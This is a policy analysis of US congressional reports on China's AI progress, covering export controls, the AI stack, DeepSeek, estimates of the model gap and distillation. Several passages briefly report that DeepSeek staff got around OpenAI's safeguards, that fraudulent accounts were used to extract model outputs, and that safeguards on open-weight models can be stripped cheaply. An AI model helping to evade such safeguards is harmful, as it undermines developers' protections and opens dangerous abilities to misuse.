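The physical loop matters most for policy. Export controls restrict the chips needed to train the largest models, but Luong argues that they do little about data gathered in Chinese factories, especially as open-weight models reduce the compute that a useful application needs. She writes only that such data "may compound into advantages" that American models can't easily match. The Chinese state has prepared for this by treating data as a factor of production, like land or labor, and letting companies record it as an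 asset on their balance sheets. Luong's argument depends on whether Chinese industrial models are better, and these policies, though evidence of what Beijing wants, don't yet show that they are.

In August 2026 the commission followed with a report on data. The Chinese news site Guancha, which is hostile to the commission, relayed Reuters' account of it in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026). The commission argued that American companies had largely used up the open internet as training material, while China was systematically collecting business and factory data unavailable online. Mike Kuiken, the commission's vice chair, said its most important recommendation was a national data strategy. He had just led the commission's first delegation to China in seven years and complained that many of the meetings it requested did not take place. Denis Simon, who studies Chinese technology, said Beijing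 regards the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. The commissioners therefore have to judge Chinese laboratories and factories largely from public documents and outside experts.

### November 2026: the stack

By 2026 the commission discussed AI mainly in terms of the stack. In June it published a plain-English glossary of the layers, and the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on November 18, has a chapter called "Silicon to Sovereignty" on China's attempt to control the whole stack, from silicon wafers to model weights. In 2024 the commissioners had already described how Huawei was building its own chips, chip software and programming tools to replace Nvidia's, and warned that policymakers paid too little attention to anything but the chips.

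Comparing the two countries at each layer of the AI stack is more useful than a single ranking because it shows where one depends on the other. In 2026 the commissioners found that chips from Huawei and Cambricon still trailed those of Nvidia and AMD, and that China also lagged in advanced chip manufacturing, memory, chip-making tools and software. Stan (2026), in *US report*, quotes their conclusion that the gap in compute was "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips".

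The evidence for "substantial" is good, but "largely" is harder to support, because Chinese companies also have smaller budgets. They may be spending less partly because they can't buy the chips they want, but nobody knows what they would have bought without the controls.

The commissioners also found that the Chinese military was seeking advanced Nvidia chips for what it calls "intelligentized warfare", as AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports. This finding supports stricter enforcement against smuggling and front companies, but it doesn't show that the controls keep the military short of compute, because military uses need comparatively few chips, as the commissioners had noted in 2024. Chinese companies were still using Nvidia chips remotely, through data centers in places such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued rules to close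 that gap in the week the report appeared, two years after the commissioners had described it.

The report contains 30 recommendations, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes those on AI. The commissioners want Congress to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Anyone exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale did not take away manufacturing capacity the United States needs, including capacity for advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and packaging (the step that joins chips and memory into one unit).

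This recommendation doesn't follow from the finding about the Chinese military. A certificate about capacity protects American buyers during a shortage. If chips were plentiful, an exporter could truthfully sign it even if the chips might reach the military, and only the existing licensing rules could block the sale. The proposal needs evidence that sales to China delay American orders. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of its licensed Hopper chips there in the third quarter of 2026, according to Stan, and has since stopped shipping them. Those sales were under 1 percent of what the four big American companies were expected to spend on AI that year, so they probably used little capacity, though larger sales in future could take up more of it.

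The commissioners proposed independent security tests and time-limited authorizations for Chinese open-weight models used in critical infrastructure, in national security or with sensitive personal data. They also want companies to disclose more about where their models come from. They based these proposals on risks to data and cybersecurity, and the measures are proportionate to those risks, since most American users could still choose a Chinese model. The measures would not address the problem Luong described, that developers in the rest of the world are building on Chinese models. Solving that problem would require American open-weight models that are as good and as cheap.

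The proposals on data have a similar weakness. The commissioners want a "US Data Initiative" to coordinate the government's data management. They also want to require data brokers to obtain consent before selling or sharing personal information, and to ban transfers of sensitive data to people under the jurisdiction of China and other adversaries, even with consent. The ban addresses the worry that China is buying Americans' data. But the advantage that worried the commission in March and August comes from data produced by machines in Chinese factories, and rules on personal data don't give American developers more factory data. Consent rules might leave them with less data, which can be justified to protect privacy but wouldn't help them catch up. The federal initiative could help if it opened useful government data to developers.

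## The House Select Committee: DeepSeek and the reports that followed

The USCC gradually widened its focus to the whole AI stack, while the Select Committee started with one company, DeepSeek, after it released R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step before it answers. On April 16, 2025, the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security.

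The report opens with a remark by an unnamed American AI executive, who said that some in the industry claimed an 18-month lead but that the lead was "closer to three months". The committee gave no other estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models and didn't explain how the executive had measured it. It also gave no test scores for R1 and no figures on papers or citations. Its evidence is about one company's chatbot and two things used to build it, chips and the outputs of other companies' models.

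### What the committee found

The finding on user data is the best supported, because DeepSeek acknowledges in its privacy policy that it sends the data to China. The company collects chat histories, device details and typing patterns, and Chinese law can compel companies to share such data with the state. The evidence of a link to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company, is weaker. The security firm Feroot found code on DeepSeek's login page that connected to China Mobile. The committee conceded that the extent of any transmission "remains unconfirmed", but stated the link as fact in its executive summary. The finding applies to DeepSeek's app and website, not to copies of the model that companies run on their own servers.

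The committee wrote that DeepSeek reportedly altered or suppressed its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85 percent of cases. The figure comes from Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI, which counted 1,156 censored questions, implying a test of about 1,360. The accompanying press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), omitted the limit to sensitive topics and gave the figure as "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses".

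The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had copied abilities from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. American industry leaders had told the committee they had "high confidence" in this. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used the models to grade and filter training data. It added that R1's phrasing resembled that of its own models. The resemblance is weak evidence, because the internet contains a lot of text written by OpenAI's models and any developer who trains on web pages will pick some of it up. Account records would be much stronger evidence, but the committee published none.

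Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat* objected that OpenAI was accusing a competitor of taking content without permission when it had done the same. OpenAI has a stake in the accusation, which is a reason to want a second source, and Anthropic and Google later reported similar activity. The committee called the distillation "unlawful", although the only rule it cited was OpenAI's terms of use, and breaking a contract is not in itself theft.

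The committee was more cautious about chips, writing that DeepSeek's model "appears" to run on Nvidia hardware. It relied on the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. The committee described tens of thousands of these as "currently restricted", but that doesn't show that DeepSeek broke the rules, because Chinese companies could legally buy the A100 until 2022, the H800 until October 2023 and the H20 at the time of the estimate. Only the H100s had no obvious legal route. The committee also wrote that Singapore had charged three people over illegal exports to DeepSeek, but the Reuters headline it cited refers to fraud charges that the media had linked to Nvidia chips.

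### From one company to wider export controls

The committee made two groups of recommendations. In the first, it asked Congress and the administration to extend export controls to chips like the H20 and to more chip-making equipment, restrict remote access to American chips, and give the Commerce Department's export control bureau more money. It also proposed rewards for whistleblowers, location checks built into exported chips, security standards to protect American models from distillation, and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese models.

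The H20 proposal follows most directly from the evidence. If half of DeepSeek's chips were a type that Nvidia could lawfully sell, better policing of smugglers would not have kept those chips out of China. According to Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, the administration had told Nvidia on April 15, before the report appeared, that sales of the H20 to China would require a license, a requirement the company expected to cost it $5.5 billion that quarter.

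RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any single training run. A country short of chips can still concentrate enough of them on one model, while having too few to run many experiments or serve many users. So R1 alone is a poor basis for concluding that the controls don't work, even though China built a strong model in spite of them, or for deciding how much stricter they should be.

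The second group of recommendations aimed to prevent "strategic surprise". The committee wanted national security agencies to monitor China's progress toward AGI, include advanced AI in their war planning and prepare for crises over it. The executive's three-month figure matters most here, because a short lead leaves little time to react. R1 had also surprised much of Washington, which was by itself a fair reason to watch Chinese laboratories more closely.

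### The model gap in months

Analysts usually estimate the lag by finding the earliest American model with similar test results and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI did this for the period since 2023, and Mahmood, an analyst at the America First Policy Institute, cited the result to the Select Committee (Mahmood, 2026). DeepSeek's technical paper on its V4 model gives the company's own estimate, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models itself. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, CAISI found the company's models behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model up to then, though still behind the leading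 American ones. CAISI has since published results that can be converted into a lag in months. The most recent estimate appears as a warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

| Date | Source | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Unnamed executive | American lead in general | About 3 months |
| January 2026 | Epoch AI, cited by Mahmood | Average since 2023 | 7 months |
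| April 2026 | DeepSeek, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations | DeepSeek V4 | 3 to 6 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber tasks |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | Chinese models | Could reach 9 months |

The three-month figure was probably too low for the general gap. It may have been fair for reasoning models then, since R1 came out about four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model. But the committee did not limit the figure to that case, and most later estimates are about twice as long or more.

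CAISI's method shows why the estimates differ. CAISI calculates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, on a scale like the Arena's, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. According to Digital Today, V4 Pro scored about 200 points more than the older Kimi K2.5, so its odds of solving a given task were about three times as high. Using nine tests in five areas, CAISI placed V4 Pro level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

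The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model solved 98.6 percent of the problems on one mathematics test and GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On PortBench, where models translate programs into another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. The mathematics test is public and has almost no unsolved problems left, while CAISI wrote PortBench itself and keeps it private so that developers can't train on it. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, had placed its model's coding ability between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test. Public tests and developers' own measurements therefore tend to understate the gap, and the 39-point gap in the Arena ratings may also be too small.

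All these estimates compare released models, and American companies hold back some of their strongest ones. The Council on Foreign Relations also suggests that the gap may be widening because American developers use AI to speed up their own research.

### *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*

A year after its DeepSeek report, the House Select Committee on China argued in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (April 2026) that China's weakness in chip-making equipment had led to weaker chips, dependence on foreign cloud services and "lagging model capabilities". It now recommended tighter controls because China was behind and needed American technology to catch up, nearly the opposite of its premise in 2025, when it had recommended them because America's lead was small. The two views are compatible, but holding both means that the size of the model gap has little influence on the policy,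 and that the committee needs evidence that China depends on American technology.

The committee had considerable evidence about China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. China spent $38 billion on foreign chip-making equipment and services in 2024. Its share of the Dutch company ASML's sales of one important type of lithography machine rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024. American officials estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licenses for Nvidia's more powerful H200, and press reports suggested that more than 400,000 could reach Chinese companies, at least twice Huawei's estimated output for 2025. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200.

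The committee also said that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had reportedly arranged to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in Malaysia. Prosecutors brought smuggling cases too, the largest over servers worth $2.5 billion. These cases are better evidence of evasion than anything in the 2025 report, although several had not yet come to trial.

The committee concluded from all this that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without Western equipment, chips, memory and stolen model capabilities, but this conclusion is too strong. Chan told the committee the same month that domestic chips made up 41 percent of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90 percent before 2023. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026. Chan agreed that the controls had slowed Chinese laboratories in the near term, but argued that they had also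 pushed Beijing to build its own supply chain and might speed up Chinese chip development in the long run.

The recommendations on hardware match the findings fairly closely. The committee asked Congress to pass six bills:

- the MATCH Act, to apply equipment controls to all of China rather than to listed companies
- the AI OVERWATCH Act, to require licenses for advanced AI chips
- the SCALE Act, to tie export limits to what China can make itself
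- the Remote Access Security Act, to let the Commerce Department control cloud access like exports
- the Chip Security Act, to require technical measures that detect diverted chips
- the STOP Shells Act, to extend restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies

The proposals on distillation are harder to justify. The committee said that it used "steal" in a broad strategic sense, which covers conduct that existing law doesn't clearly forbid. It wanted the government to treat distillation as industrial espionage and define it as a controlled technology transfer. Its suggested definition would cover even a customer with a genuine, paid account who broke a provider's terms of service by training a competing system on the provider's outputs. Private companies would then help determine what counts as a controlled transfer whenever they rewrote their terms.

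The committee also wanted the Commerce Department to consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed companies. Zhipu had been on the list since January 2025. Seventeen months later it released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Zhipu's case gives little reason to expect that a listing would stop the other three, though Zhipu might have done better without the restrictions.

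### How much does distillation explain?

On April 16, 2026, the committee held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Mahmood and Chan gave different accounts of Chinese progress, but neither doubted that distillation was happening on a large scale. Anthropic had said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Google had seen a sharp rise in attempts to distill its Gemini models, from China and elsewhere.

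Those numbers show the size of the effort but not how much it helped. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, less than 0.1 percent of the 36 trillion that Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max. But developers use distilled material mainly in the later stages of training, where a small amount of good data can change a model a lot.

In the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, Mahmood and his colleagues try to infer the benefit of distillation from the timing of Chinese releases. They argue that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025, and that a repeated cycle of distillation and release explains this better than independent innovation. Without distillation, they write, America's lead "might be far larger than seven months".

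Heavy distillation would probably produce a steady lag, but so could other causes. Chinese developers can read American research, learn from new products what is possible, and increase their own computing power at a similar pace. A better test would compare the lag before and after late 2024, when, according to American agencies, the distillation campaigns began. Epoch's seven-month average covers both periods, so it can't show a change. Ahmed's warning of a nine-month lag would be hard to use as a second test, because Ahmed names export controls and China's still maturing chip systems as causes, and their effects would be hard to separate from those of American companies' crackdown on distillation.

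Chan called the distillation campaigns serious but said that they "do not fully explain" the progress of Chinese laboratories. He pointed to their published papers and technical reports, which American researchers recognize as real innovations. DeepSeek developed a form of sparse attention, which lets a model process long texts without comparing every word with every other, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot published a different design for the same purpose. These papers are good evidence that the laboratories did not only copy, because the outputs of a secret model reveal very little about its internal design. But the designs explain the laboratories' low costs better than their models' high ability, so DeepSeek could have invented its architecture and still taken some of its models' reasoning skill from OpenAI.

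Chan also cited authorship at the NeurIPS conference, where Chinese researchers accounted for as much as half of the total in 2022. This is weaker evidence, because the count, from a Carnegie Endowment study, seems to include Chinese researchers working in America, as MacroPolo's did. It makes independent progress plausible but doesn't show how many of them work in Chinese laboratories.

Chinese publications can also support the other side. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviews dozens of academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and finds that some are aimed specifically at acquiring the reasoning abilities of Western models. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) adds that once one Chinese company has acquired such abilities, others can distill its models. Companies that used no fraudulent accounts may therefore also have benefited.

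Comparing the same Chinese model trained with and without the distilled data would provide the most informative evidence, but only the Chinese developers could easily do this. The public evidence supports Chan's modest claim that distillation is one cause among several, but it doesn't show how large a cause it is.

If distillation explains most of China's progress, blocking it would lengthen the American lead considerably, but if it explains only a little, blocking it would protect American companies' property without changing the race much. Chan therefore wanted most of the effort to go into fixing America's own weaknesses: slow construction of power supplies, too few strong open-weight models, and too little compute for university researchers, a shortage the NSCAI had complained about in 2021.

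### The joint report of November 2026

Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, opened a joint investigation two weeks after the hearing. The Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) cites the spread of cheap Chinese models in America and concern about distillation as reasons for the investigation. The two committees published their report on November 20.

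Its third finding is that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models. The Select Committee had made a similar accusation about one company in 2025, and the chairmen now extended it to Chinese AI in general. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the investigation's sources included classified briefings, consultations with American developers and a September advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026).

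The advisory makes the accusation much more credible than it was when it relied on OpenAI's word. But evidence that six leading companies distilled American models doesn't show that "much" of their progress came from doing so. Outsiders can't judge whether the report's classified annex contains evidence of that. The word "apparent" is also misleading, because a model that acquired its abilities through distillation still has them.

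The chairmen also found that American companies chose Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and because no American open-weight model matched them on price and performance. The chairmen had requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. The experience of three companies can show why a business chooses a Chinese model, but not how common that choice is across the economy.

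The chairmen also warned that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. In September an American developer had reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model from five months earlier. That gap is only slightly shorter than six months, and CAISI's July results had already implied a gap of about four months. The chairmen had a better argument: anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. A dangerous ability then becomes available to criminals everywhere, even if American companies have moved further ahead.

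Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts 12 recommendations. The chairmen want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for documenting where models come from, and regular evaluations of Chinese models. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The initiative follows well from what the companies told the chairmen, and the USCC's November recommendations included no such step. It would be worth pursuing regardless of whether Chinese developers had copied their models or invented them. The case for penalizing distillation depends much more on the third finding.

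### Bills and rules

The government both tightened and loosened its controls on chips. The April 2025 license requirement for the H20 was close to what the committee wanted, but the January 2026 rule on the H200 replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case decisions, subject to volume caps and outside testing. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rules on remote access met a request the committee had first made in *DeepSeek Unmasked*.

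The White House and Congress acted on distillation within weeks of the hearing. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* reports that the White House accused China in late April of industrial-scale campaigns to steal American AI technology. Around the same time, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a package of export control bills that included the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*. Bills approved in committee still need to pass both chambers.

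In June a representative filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2026) that would require the Commerce Department to report every year on China's advanced AI capabilities, including its chips and supply chains. Congress could then consult an official assessment instead of an unnamed executive's estimate.
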